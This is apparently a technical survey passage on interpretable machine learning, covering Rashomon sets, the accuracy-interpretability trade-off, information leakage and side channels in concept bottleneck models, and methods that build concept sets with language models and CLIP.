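Interpretability can also raise accuracy. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms she tried on a fixed data set differed in performance by at most 1%. Because the team could interpret the results, they found faults in the data and false assumptions about how it had been produced. Fixing these improved the predictions more than any change of algorithm did, a benefit that a benchmark with fixed data cannot measure.

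### Many good models, and perhaps a simple one

Rudin's explanation for these results rests on the *Rashomon set*, the set of models that are almost as accurate as the best one. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. The statistician Leo Breiman borrowed it in 2001 for data that many different models fit about equally well. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the set as

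{ f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

Here F is the family of models, L(f) is the loss of model f on the training data, f* is the best model in the family, and θ is a chosen tolerance. If the best tree misclassifies 20% of the examples and θ is 0.01, the set contains every tree that misclassifies at most 21%. The *Rashomon ratio* is the share of the family that belongs to the set.

If the Rashomon set is large, it probably contains a model that people can read. Semenova and colleagues prove that it does, assuming that the simpler family of models can closely approximate the more complex one. They also suggest first comparing several very different standard methods on the data set, which takes little computation. If the methods perform alike, the Rashomon set may well be large, and the harder search for a readable model is likely to succeed.

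Label noise helps explain why large Rashomon sets are common. Suppose two models misclassify 5% and 9% of cases, and noise then flips each correct label with a probability of 20%. The measured error rates become 23% and 25.4%, so the gap shrinks from 4 points to 2.4. On 1,000 test cases, the standard error of the better model's error rate also rises from about 0.7 points to 1.3. With labels this noisy, a real advantage for the more complex model is hard to detect.

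Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, explain how noise leads to simpler models. Noise increases the variance of the loss, which widens the gap between performance on training data and on new data. An analyst who sees this gap when testing on held-out data switches to a simpler family of models. Good models make up a larger share of that family (the share is called the Rashomon ratio), so an even simpler one may be among them. When the researchers added noise to four real data sets, cross-validation (repeated testing on held-out portions of the data) selected shallower trees. Across 19 data sets, the Rashomon ratio fell as the trees grew deeper or the linear models used more variables.

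The link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments rather than tight mathematical bounds. Simpler models may also still be hard to read. Noise might lead an analyst to replace trees of depth 12 with trees of depth 7, which can still have 128 leaves.

### From tables to pixels, text and actions

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tabular data. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) argues that when the Rashomon effect is large, there is generally no trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. But she limits the argument to "noisy" problems, in which the same input can have different outcomes. For example, two people with identical records may behave differently after leaving prison. She classes computer vision and language as non-noisy, since a picture of a chair, for instance, always shows a chair, and she agrees that very complex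 networks dominate in both fields.

The older dispute was partly about which models count as simple. Breiman believed that accuracy generally required complexity, but Rudin thinks the only simple models he had in mind were linear models and the trees his own greedy algorithm produced. She counts any model that fits on a page as simple, such as an additive model or an optimised tree. An additive model can represent a risk that falls with age and then levels off, which a linear model cannot. An experiment whose only interpretable model is linear regression will therefore tend to exaggerate how much accuracy is lost by using one.

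The 2020 bottleneck results fit Rudin's boundary. The bottleneck lost accuracy on identifying bird species, which is close to a non-noisy problem, but lost none on grading knee X-rays, where radiologists can disagree. The match is only suggestive, because the tasks also differ in other ways, above all in how completely the concepts determine the answer.

For images, Rudin's 2018 paper describes networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures, such as the head of a typical blue jay, and reports that they are nearly as accurate as the networks they were adapted from. People can read the comparison, but the features it uses still come from a deep network. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) applies the Rashomon argument to large neural networks, where many models with different internal workings perform equally well and training can narrow the choice.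 However, the existence of many such models does not guarantee that any of them is readable.

The theory fits agents even less well, because Semenova and colleagues assume that examples are drawn independently, while an agent's next situation depends on its last action. Small errors can also accumulate. An agent that independently picks a wrong action on 1% of steps will make at least one mistake in about 87% of 200-step episodes. Some of these mistakes will be harmless and others will end the episode, so 99% agreement with a good policy is a poor predictor of the return.

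Recent measurements on tabular data mostly find that interpretable models lose little performance, though the loss is not always zero. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compares a black box with an additive model built from smooth curves. The black box has an AUC of 0.917 and the additive model 0.900, where AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The paper concludes that an accurate black box with explanations added afterwards loses little of what the interpretable model would have shown. That conclusion concerns how well the explanations predict, so it does not address Rudin's objection that an explanation can predict well and still misdescribe the computation.

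*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews two studies. In one, on 16 bio-pharmaceutical tasks, opaque combinations of models were more accurate than trees and rule lists by a limited margin. The other, on public-policy problems, found no direct trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compares 16 methods on 216 data sets, but all of them are interpretable, so its rankings do not show how much performance is lost by choosing an interpretable model over an opaque one. They do show that the choice of interpretable model matters. Additive models built by boosting and formulas found by automated search generally performed best when the output was a number, while no method led consistently for yes/no outputs.

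*Improving Explanations* (2026) cites the argument that researchers seldom observe the trade-off between interpretability and performance in practice, largely because interpretability has no objective measure. Without one, researchers also cannot show that the trade-off is absent.

### What a fair comparison needs

Rudin notes that tuning an algorithm often changes its results more than switching to another algorithm, and that publication habits encourage researchers to tune their own method carefully and the baseline poorly. The resulting bias can favor either kind of model, since a bottleneck looks better against a poorly tuned standard network and a black box looks better against a poorly tuned decision tree.

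Both models should therefore use the same backbone, the large network that turns the raw input into features. They should also be trained on the same data, including the concept labels, as in the comparison with the multitask network. Comparing against an opaque network trained without those labels is fair only if the question is what a team without labels should build.

Models should also be given equal computing time and tuning effort, with the same number of settings tried for each. Each model should be trained several times so that readers can see whether a difference between models exceeds the variation between runs. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* sets a search budget for each method and reports more than 700,000 training runs in all. The training procedures can differ, but each should be up to date, with a modern search algorithm for a tree and a modern optimiser for a network.

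Accuracy should be reported with the size of the explanation, measured as the number of leaves in a tree or the number of concepts and non-zero weights in a linear head. A single accuracy figure is not enough, because a tree that matches a black box at 500 leaves may fall well behind at 20. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with linear models and small trees, moving to additive models and then to complex ones, and measuring how much performance improves at each step. Size is most useful for comparing models of the same family. A tree with 20 leaves and a formula with 20 weights may not be equally easy to follow, and only a test with users can show whether they are.

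## Information that gets past the named concepts

The head of a concept bottleneck model receives numbers, which can encode more than yes/no answers. Training can therefore produce unintended leakage, in which a concept's value carries information about the output beyond the named concept. Designers can also deliberately add a *side channel*, a path that carries unnamed information to the head. Either can recover accuracy that an incomplete concept set would lose, but the named concepts then no longer fully explain the output.

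### How one value can hold two facts

In the earlier coin example, the correct answer is "yes" if exactly one of two coins shows heads. A model that names only the first coin cannot beat 50% if it passes on a plain yes or no. Suppose its encoder instead produces these soft values:

| First coin | Second coin | Value for "first coin shows heads" | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | 0.9 | No |
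| Heads | Tails | 0.8 | Yes |
| Tails | Heads | 0.2 | Yes |
| Tails | Tails | 0.1 | No |

After rounding, concept accuracy is 100%. Yet a decision tree of depth 2 can recover the second coin from the unrounded value by testing whether it is above 0.5, then comparing it with 0.85 if it is and with 0.15 if it isn't. Another depth-2 tree gives the task answer directly, by choosing "yes" for values between 0.15 and 0.85. Task accuracy rises from 50% to 100%, although the model still names only one coin. A user who sees 0.8 would probably take it for slight doubt about the first coin, when it means that the second coin shows tails.

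The concept loss does little to prevent this leakage. An encoder that always gives 0.9 or 0.1 has an average cross-entropy of 0.105, compared with 0.164 for the leaky encoder. In joint training with λ = 1, leaking adds 0.059 to the concept loss but can cut the task loss from 0.693 (pure guessing) to almost nothing. A larger λ mostly narrows the range of values the encoder uses to leak. If the encoder uses 0.999 and 0.99 for heads, and 0.01 and 0.001 for tails, the extra concept loss is only about 0.005, and λ would have to exceed 150 before leaking raised the total loss. A label predictor that receives logits can still tell these values apart easily, because 0.999 becomes 6.9 and 0.99 becomes 4.6.

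### What the concept values contain in practice

In 2021, two groups found that trained bottlenecks leak information. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues retrained the knee X-ray model with only one of its ten findings at a time. The joint model's errors on the grade were between 0.44 and 0.50, close to the 0.42 it reached with all ten. A head given the true value of the same finding had errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the finding. The true value of one finding is therefore not enough to predict the grade as accurately as the joint model did, so most of the information must have come through the concept value without belonging to the concept.

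The sequential model, whose encoder is not trained on the grades, was much closer to the comparison head, with slightly lower error for nine findings and equal error for the tenth. This advantage is weak evidence of leakage, because a graded estimate from the X-ray may measure a finding better than a radiologist's label does.

Margeloiu and colleagues also made saliency maps for the bird concepts. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg color" missed the leg, in both joint and independent models. They suspect that saliency methods may be poorly suited to this use. Another explanation is that the labels are the same for every photograph of a species, so an encoder can get the wing pattern right by recognising the species from any part of the bird.

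Separate training does not stop leakage either. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). They removed every four and five from the data, then trained an encoder on two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". Both concepts were false for every remaining digit, so their true values could not help distinguish odd digits from even ones. Yet a head trained on the encoder's probabilities told odd from even with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

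The encoder was never trained on labels for odd or even. Its probabilities still leaked information about this because they depend on how far a digit lies from the boundary between "four" and "not a four", and that distance reflects the digit's general shape. Mahinpei and colleagues found that the value for "four" had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction of variation in the images. That direction alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy. Similarly, if a predicted value for "increased tremors" helps to diagnose Parkinson's disease, this does not prove that tremors and the disease are correlated in the data.

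An incomplete concept set makes the problem worse. In another test, Mahinpei and colleagues used three independent yes/no concepts and an output that was "yes" when at least two were true. A jointly trained model with only two of the concepts reached an AUC of 0.999, whereas a network given the true values of those two reached 0.875. Each of the joint model's two concept values also predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75. The researchers then added an unnamed unit, hoping it would represent the missing concept and keep information about it out of the named ones. It did not do so consistently, and it sometimes also encoded information about the named concepts.

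### Measuring leakage

The digit experiment suggests a general test for leakage, which is to check whether concepts that are irrelevant to the output still help predict it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) applies this test to whole bottlenecks. It selects the few concepts whose true values correlate least with the output, then trains one simple classifier to predict the output from their true values and another to predict it from their predicted values. If the second classifier does much better, the predicted values leak information.

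Parisini and colleagues measure leakage for each concept with mutual information. Their *concepts-task leakage* score for concept i is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

Here ĉᵢ is the predicted value, cᵢ the true one, and H(y) the total uncertainty about the output. In the coin example, the true value of the first coin carries 0 bits about the answer, the leaky value carries 1 bit, and the total uncertainty is 1 bit, so the score is 1, the maximum. A second score, *interconcept leakage*, covers information about other concepts:

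ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

It is positive when two predicted concepts reveal more about each other than the true ones do.

These scores detect differences that accuracy does not show. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on pictures of simple 3D shapes, one with λ = 0.1 and one with λ = 0.01. Both had perfect concept and task accuracy. The researchers then replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, which should not lower task accuracy. The first model matched a head trained on true concepts, but the second fell 67 percentage points below it. Both leakage scores were higher for the second model. Across eight data sets, the correlation between the concepts-task score and this kind of drop ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. For an older leakage score that requires training extra neural networks, it ranged from −0.06 to 0.82.

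Parisini and colleagues also used the scores to look for causes of leakage. Leakage fell as λ rose but levelled off above zero, and models often failed to learn the task when λ was above about 10. Logits leaked more than probabilities. Removing concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and using a linear head for a nonlinear task increased it in 7 of 9. A linear head may be easy to read, but if it is too simple for the task, training can move the missing computation into the concept values, where it can't be read.

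The concepts-task score is computed for one concept at a time, so it can miss leaked information that is useful only when concepts are combined. Suppose one concept value leaks the result of a second coin, another leaks the result of a third, and the answer depends on whether those two coins match. Neither value alone helps predict the answer, so both scores are 0, but a head that combines them could answer perfectly. Knab and colleagues report that the field still has no standard procedure for checking whether concepts leak.

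Researchers also disagree about whether hard concepts can leak. Parisini and colleagues treat hard, independently trained models as free of leakage by construction, because a rounded value can't carry information beyond the concept itself. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes/no concepts, defined by random cuts through the data, can capture much of how the data are distributed. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) likewise counts information that arrives through irrelevant hard concepts as leakage. The two sides define leakage differently. If it means more information than the true labels contain, accurate hard concepts don't leak. But ten yes/no values can separate 1,024 groups of inputs, and a head can use those groups even if the concept names have nothing to do with the task.

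### Adding the missing bottleneck

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the training objective. The concept loss rewards an encoder when each concept can be recovered from its value, but no term in the standard loss penalises the encoder for putting other information into that value. A single value could encode the entire input and still have a perfect concept loss.

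Their remedy, the *minimal concept bottleneck model*, adds a term that makes each value predictable from its concept label alone. For yes/no concepts, training minimises

L_Y + β Σⱼ L_C + γ Σⱼ (zⱼ − tⱼ)²

Here zⱼ is the value for concept j, and the target tⱼ is 3 if the concept is true and −3 if it is false. The weight β has the same role as λ, and γ sets the strength of the new term. The penalty pulls all the values for "true" towards 3, which shrinks the differences between them that could carry a hidden code. Training also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each value before it reaches the head. In the coin example, the logits for 0.9 and 0.8 are 2.2 and 1.4. With the noise, even the best guess about which one the encoder produced is right only about 66% of the time. If the penalty narrows the gap to 0.2, this falls to 54%.

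Almudévar and colleagues tested the method on five image data sets from which they had deliberately left out some relevant properties. The data sets included MPI3D (objects held by a robot arm), Shapes3D (simple shapes in a coloured room), CIFAR-10 (everyday photographs in ten classes) and AwA2 (photographs of animals). The researchers measured how much the concept values reduced uncertainty about the omitted properties, beyond what the true concepts already revealed.

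| Data set | Leakage, ordinary bottleneck | Leakage, minimal (low γ) | Leakage, minimal (high γ) | Task accuracy, ordinary | Task accuracy, minimal (low γ) | Task accuracy, minimal (high γ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 10.7% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 92.7% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 18.0% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 72.4% | 70.5% |
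| Birds (CUB) | 3.8% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 78.3% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 | 1.4% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 90.6% | 88.7% |

On the first two data sets, most of the ordinary bottleneck's accuracy came from leakage. The task was to name an object's shape from concepts that predict shape poorly. The ordinary model was almost always right, while the strict minimal model was right only 25% to 30% of the time. Models that pass only yes/no concepts to the head scored about the same, with 24.2% on MPI3D and 29.7% on Shapes3D, so these figures are probably close to the highest accuracy the named concepts allow.

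The method worked less well on photographs. On CIFAR-10, the strongest penalty barely reduced leakage but still lowered accuracy by 3.3 points. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing leakage completely remains difficult for highly varied images. On bird photographs, the weak penalty did not lower accuracy, but its effect on leakage was smaller than the variation between runs. The strong penalty lowered accuracy by about four points and reduced leakage by not much more than that variation. Concept accuracy stayed within half a point of the ordinary model's on all three photographic data sets, so the method does not appear to damage the concepts themselves.

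The leakage measure is also incomplete, because on Shapes3D it tracks only the colours of the floor and walls. The weakly penalised model had little leakage by this measure but still classified every shape correctly, which suggests that its concept values encoded the shape directly.

### Two vectors for each concept

Instead of suppressing the extra information, a designer can make room for it. Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues did this in 2022 with the *concept embedding model*, which represents each concept by a list of numbers (a vector) instead of a single value. The encoder computes two vectors from the input for each concept, c⁺ for "true" and c⁻ for "false", and estimates from them the probability p that the concept is true. The head receives the mixture

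p·c⁺ + (1 − p)·c⁻

Suppose the vectors for "crest" are (1.0, 0.4) and (−0.8, 0.1), and p is 0.7. The mixture is (0.46, 0.31). If a user confirms that the bird has a crest, p becomes 1 and the head receives (1.0, 0.4). The encoder computes new vectors for each photograph, so for another crested bird the head might receive (0.2, 1.3). During training, the model randomly replaces some of its probabilities with the true values so that the head learns to respond to corrections.

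The concept loss applies only to p, so the vectors can hold any amount of other information about the photograph as long as p stays accurate. With 112 concepts and vectors of 16 numbers each, the head receives 1,792 numbers, but the user sees only 112 probabilities. The head can assign different species to two birds with identical probabilities, and the user cannot see why. Even a linear head no longer gives each concept a fixed weight, because the concept's vector changes from one photograph to the next.

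Concept embeddings make accuracy nearly independent of the concepts. Parisini and colleagues cite the original experiments on birds, in which removing up to 90% of the concepts left accuracy essentially unchanged. This helps a team with few labels, but it also means that the removed concepts had contributed almost nothing to accuracy. Contrary to the original paper, they conclude that concept embeddings favour accuracy over interpretability and do not resolve the trade-off between them. In their own tests, stronger concept supervision made each vector more informative about both its own concept and the others.

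Almudévar and colleagues found that embeddings were no more accurate than ordinary jointly trained bottlenecks on any of five data sets, once variation between runs was taken into account, probably because the ordinary models were already leaking enough information to make up for the missing concepts. The embeddings also kept more information about the omitted properties than a standard network with no concepts did (43.2% against 35.0% on MPI3D, and 27.2% against 19.8% on CIFAR-10).

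### Side channels

A side channel keeps the named concepts as single values and sends the extra information separately. The head computes f(c, z), where c holds the concepts and z holds unnamed values computed from the input. Some policies for teams of agents use similar paths. In the simplest version, often called a residual, the channel adds a term to the score. In the earlier cardinal example, the three concepts gave a score of 1.15 and a probability of 0.76. If a residual adds −1.80, the score falls to −0.65 and the probability to 0.34. The contributions of the red body and the crest are still exact, but the concepts alone no longer determine the answer.

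Other side channels are harder to recognise. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) includes a model that learns logical rules over concepts and uses an opaque network to choose which rule applies to each input. People can read the chosen rule but not why the network chose it. If different rules give different answers for the same concepts, the network can determine the answer through its choice of rule.

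Debot and Marra separate two properties that tend to get confused in such designs. A model has *functional interpretability* if people can read the function that produces the output, such as a linear formula or a rule. It has *representation interpretability* if people know what every input to that function means. A linear head that puts all its weight on one unnamed unit has only functional interpretability, while a neural network that uses only named concepts has only representation interpretability. The two properties can also conflict. In the coin problem with both coins named, the concepts are complete, but a linear head cannot combine them correctly, so training will lead the model to supply the answer through a side channel. A more flexible head would depend less on a side channel.

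Combining hard concepts with a side channel can block accidental leakage while still letting in missing information. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) describes how Havasi and colleagues did this in 2022 by adding a channel of unnamed yes/no values to make up for the accuracy lost when hard concepts are trained independently. They also made the model predict concepts *autoregressively*, one after another, with each prediction taking the earlier ones into account. If the model has already predicted a hooked beak, for example, it can raise its estimate for talons.

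Predicting concepts in sequence makes them more consistent but cannot replace information that no concept contains. Almudévar and colleagues tested an autoregressive model that scored 24.2% on MPI3D, no better than other models with hard concepts. Any larger gain has to come from the unnamed values in the side channel, and a few are enough to make the concepts redundant. Eight yes/no values have 256 combinations, so they could identify each of the 200 bird species. According to *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models*, the side channel improves the performance of hard bottlenecks but sacrifices interpretability and the ability to correct the model through its concepts.

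### Paying for accuracy with explanation

The input x contains I(y; x | c) bits of information about the answer y that the true concepts c do not. A model that predicts y more accurately than the true concepts allow must be using some of this extra information, whether through leakage, embeddings or a side channel. The model's explanation does not include the extra information it used.

Debot and Marra measure this by switching off the side channel. They replace its value for each input with its distribution over the whole training set, so that it no longer depends on the input. Their *sidechannel independence score* is the share of predictions that stay the same. If 600 of 1,000 test predictions stay the same, the score is 60%. The 95% margin is about 4.3 points by the inequality they use; their paper gives 2 points, which is too narrow.

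The score also sets a limit on how much accuracy the channel can add. Each answer that the channel corrects is a prediction that changes when the channel is off, so

accuracy with the channel − accuracy without it ≤ 1 − score

A model that rises from 50% to 75% accuracy with its channel on can therefore have a score of at most 75%. To control how much a model relies on the channel, Debot and Marra add a training penalty for differences between its predictions with and without the channel. They report that models trained only for accuracy depend heavily on their side channels, and that the penalty substantially reduces this dependence. The penalty cannot remove the limit above, but it can reduce a model's use of the channel for information its concepts already cover.

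The score assumes that the concepts themselves don't leak, as Debot and Marra note. This is a serious gap when the concepts are soft. If the side channel is penalized, a model can lower its training loss by encoding the same information in the concept values, where the score cannot detect it. The model could then have a perfect score and still rely on unnamed information. The score would need to be combined with hard concepts or a penalty like that of the minimal bottleneck.

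Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues instead, in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, that some leakage is worth having, because real concept sets are almost always incomplete and few people will use an inaccurate model. He calls leakage *benign* if the extra information covers what the concepts leave out and each concept's own information sits in a separate part that a user can edit without disturbing the rest. To encourage this, he adds a loss term that measures the task error after the true concepts replace the predicted ones. The head then learns to use the named values for what they cover and the other units for the rest.

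Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on birds with only 22 of the concepts. An independently trained bottleneck reached 47.6% accuracy. A model with 500 additional unnamed units and the new loss term reached 73.3% and predicted the concepts about equally well. He compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, about as many as two independent bottlenecks share when they differ only in their random starting point (4.5). Without the new loss term, the overlap was 2.0. He asks why anyone who considers the first model interpretable should not say the same of the second.

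The two models rank the named concepts similarly, but their accuracy differs by 25.7 points, so the unnamed units must change at least a quarter of the answers relative to the plain bottleneck. Comparing only the five largest weights can miss this, because many small weights add up. If all values lie between 0 and 1, five concepts with a weight of 2 each can contribute at most 10 to a score, while 500 units with a weight of 0.05 each can contribute 25.

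Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that with incomplete concepts, even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. This conflates explaining why a bird belongs to its species with explaining why the model gave its answer. Incomplete concepts cannot fully explain the bird's species, but if the head receives only hard concept values, those values determine the model's answer, even when it is wrong. A user who wants to check how the model reached a decision needs an explanation of the model's answer, and leakage removes it.

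Another of Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments weakens the usual test of interpretability. He took an ordinary network with no concept loss and no bottleneck, chose 22 of its internal units, and trained it with the new loss term. The network then responded correctly when he set those units to the true concept values. This shows, as he argues, that the loss term works, but it also shows that a largely opaque network can learn to accept corrections. A good response to corrections therefore does not prove that the concepts explain the rest of a network's behaviour. He does not address whether leakage may do more harm when the data change after training, an objection he considers legitimate but not specific to concept models.

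His strongest point is the practical one that a bird-identification app is clearly more useful with 73% accuracy and a partial explanation than with 48% and a complete one. The choice is harder for a doctor. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the biopsy concepts record. If the model learns to encode an estimate of spread in its value for tumour grade, a doctor who corrects the grade may unknowingly change that estimate too. With an explicit side channel, she would at least know that something other than the listed concepts had influenced the recommendation, and she could see from the independence score how often this happens.

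Parisini and colleagues recommend training several heads on the true concept labels before building the encoder, ranging from a linear head to a complex network. If only the complex heads do well, the concepts are sufficient but a linear head will encourage leakage. If none does well, the concept set is incomplete, and the team must add concepts or accept either lower accuracy or unnamed information. If no more labelled concepts are available, they advise against using a concept-based model for that task.

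## Where the concepts come from

In the original design, people label every training example for every concept, so N examples and k concepts require N × k judgements. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, has more than a million training images, and *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a bottleneck for it with 4,505 concepts. Labelling a million images for that many concepts would take about 4.5 billion judgements, which is more than 600 years of full-time work for one person at one second per judgement. At the same speed, the 3.7 million judgements for the bird photographs would take about half a year.

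Describing each class once would reduce the number of judgements needed for ImageNet to 4.5 million, but the labels would be less accurate. Either way, somebody has to choose the concepts. Knab and colleagues distinguish concept semantics, the choice of concepts and their meanings, from concept grounding, the detection of those concepts in the data. Newer methods automate one or both.

### Fitting concepts to a finished network

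Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues introduced the *post-hoc concept bottleneck model* in 2022. The name refers to when the concept layer is added, and the finished model is still a real bottleneck. Building one takes four steps:

1. Freeze a network that is already trained. It turns each picture into a list of features.
2. For each concept, collect some pictures that show it and some that don't, and find a direction in the feature space that separates the two groups. This direction is the *concept activation vector*.
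3. Measure how far a new picture's features lie along that direction. The result is the concept value.
4. Train a new head on the concept values.

A simple way to do the second step is to subtract one group's average features from the other's. Suppose striped animals average (2.0, 1.0) on two features and other animals average (0.5, 1.5). The direction for "striped" is then (1.5, −0.5). A picture with features (1.8, 1.0) gets a value of 1.5 × 1.8 − 0.5 × 1.0 = 2.2, and one with features (0.6, 1.4) gets 0.2.

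This method needs labels only for the example pictures, not for the whole training set. It needs no labels if the frozen network is the image encoder from CLIP, a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained on captioned pictures. The two networks produce similar lists of numbers for a picture and a phrase that fits it, so the list for the phrase "striped" can serve as the direction.

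Post-hoc bottlenecks needed fewer labels but were much less accurate than unrestricted models. According to *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, those built from labelled examples reached 70.5% on CIFAR-10, 43.2% on CIFAR-100 and 59.6% on birds, while unrestricted models on the same backbones reached 88.8%, 70.1% and 76.7%. Using CLIP phrases raised the bottlenecks' accuracy to 84.5% on CIFAR-10 and 56.0% on CIFAR-100. Adding a residual recovered most of the loss, but it also let information bypass the concepts.

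### Asking a language model for the list

The label-free method uses the language model GPT-3 to choose concepts and CLIP to detect them, and it works with any backbone:

1. Ask GPT-3 for the most important features of each class, the things commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to.
2. Delete phrases longer than 30 characters, phrases too close to a class name or to each other, and phrases that CLIP hardly finds in the training images.
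3. Score every training image against every remaining phrase with CLIP. These scores replace human labels.
4. Train a linear layer on the backbone's features so that each output rises and falls with the CLIP scores for its phrase. The training gives most weight to images with very high scores. Drop any concept whose output matches its scores poorly on held-out images.
5. Train a linear head with a penalty that leaves only 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class.

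The procedure took from a few minutes to 20 hours on one graphics processor. In the results below, Places365 is a collection of scene images, and the last column gives results for an unrestricted network with the same limit on weights in its final layer.

| Data set | Concepts | Label-free bottleneck | Unrestricted network | Unrestricted, sparse final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 86.4% | 88.8% | 83.0% |
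| CIFAR-100 | 824 | 65.1% | 70.1% | 58.3% |
| Birds (CUB) | 211 | 74.3% | 76.7% | 76.0% |
| Places365 | 2,202 | 43.7% | 48.6% | 38.5% |
| ImageNet | 4,505 | 72.0% | 76.1% | 74.4% |

The bottleneck lost between 2.4 and 5.0 points. On ImageNet, the sparse final layer accounts for 1.8 of the 4.2 points lost, and the concepts account for the rest. On both CIFAR sets and Places365, the bottleneck did better than the sparse network without a bottleneck, so sparsity may explain the whole loss there.

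LaBo (Yue Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses longer descriptions. GPT-3 writes whole sentences about each class, an algorithm selects a varied subset that separates the classes well, and the CLIP similarity between a picture and a sentence is the concept's value. Estimates of how much accuracy LaBo loses vary. *Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) reports 68.9% for LaBo on ImageNet and 73.3% for an ordinary linear classifier on the same CLIP features, a loss of 4.4 points. *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 72.1% and 72.6%, a loss of 0.5 points.

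Some machine-written concepts can't be seen in a photograph. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, found "loud music" among the label-free concepts, and one of the main concepts LaBo used to identify a goldfinch was that the birds visit feeders. The models are accurate anyway, so it is unclear whether the wording of the concepts matters.

### When any words will do

In 2023, An Yan and colleagues found that a large enough set of randomly chosen concepts could come close to the accuracy of a carefully selected set. The reason is easiest to see with two features, z₁ and z₂, and two meaningless "concepts" computed from them:

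a = z₁ + 2z₂

b = 3z₁ − z₂

The concepts a and b determine both features exactly, since z₁ = (a + 2b)/7 and z₂ = (3a − b)/7. Any weighted sum of the features is therefore also a weighted sum of a and b, so a linear head on the two concepts can match any linear classifier on the features.

Srivastava and colleagues proved a general version. Suppose the backbone produces d features, the concept layer computes k random weighted sums of them, and w holds the weights of a linear classifier on the features. The best linear head on the random concepts reproduces that classifier's score with an expected squared error of at most

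λ_max · (1 − k/d) · ‖w‖² if k < d, and 0 if k ≥ d

Here λ_max is the largest variance of the features in any direction. The bound falls linearly with the number of concepts and reaches zero when there are as many concepts as features. The label-free ImageNet model has 4,505 concepts and a backbone with 2,048 features, so random weights in its concept layer would lose no information. High accuracy with thousands of concepts is therefore no evidence that the concepts are meaningful, as Tapli and colleagues also found with their random strings of letters.

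Srivastava and colleagues propose limiting how many concepts each class may use. The *number of effective concepts*, or NEC, is the average number of non-zero weights per class in the head:

NEC = (number of non-zero weights in the head) / (number of classes)

With an NEC of 5, the head can't reassemble a thousand features from random sums, because it receives only about five sums for each class. Five concepts are also few enough for a person to read. Showing only the top five concepts of a model that uses more is not a substitute for the limit, because the rest also affect its predictions. In bird models trained without the limit, deleting all but the five largest weights per class changed 49% of the label-free model's predictions and 81% of LaBo's.

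### Looking for the concept in the picture

VLG-CBM, by Srivastava and colleagues, starts from a similar list of machine-written concepts but checks them against each training image. The object detector Grounding DINO takes an image and the concepts listed for its class, draws a box around each concept it finds, and gives each box a confidence score. The method discards boxes that score below 0.15 and any concept that never gets a box. The remaining boxes determine a yes/no label for each remaining concept in each image. The concept layer trains on these labels, sometimes with the image cropped to a single box, and is followed by a sparse head.

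The table below compares the methods with the NEC fixed at 5 and CLIP as the backbone. The last column gives Zhao and colleagues' figures for a linear classifier on the same kind of CLIP features, with no concepts and no limit on weights.

| Data set | Random concepts | Label-free | LaBo | VLG-CBM | No concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 67.6% | 84.1% | 78.7% | 88.6% | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 29.5% | 56.5% | 44.8% | 65.7% | 69.8% |
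| ImageNet | 18.0% | 52.9% | 24.3% | 59.7% | 72.6% |
| Birds (CUB) | 25.4% | 31.4% | 42.0% | 60.4% | 67.4% |

Without the limit, LaBo comes close to the unrestricted classifier on ImageNet, but with the limit it is only about six points above random. VLG-CBM loses nothing on CIFAR-10 but 7 points on birds and 13 on ImageNet, so keeping explanations short enough to read still lowers accuracy when there are many classes. A stronger backbone reduces the loss. With an image network trained on ImageNet itself, VLG-CBM reached 73.2% at the same limit, about three points below the unrestricted network.

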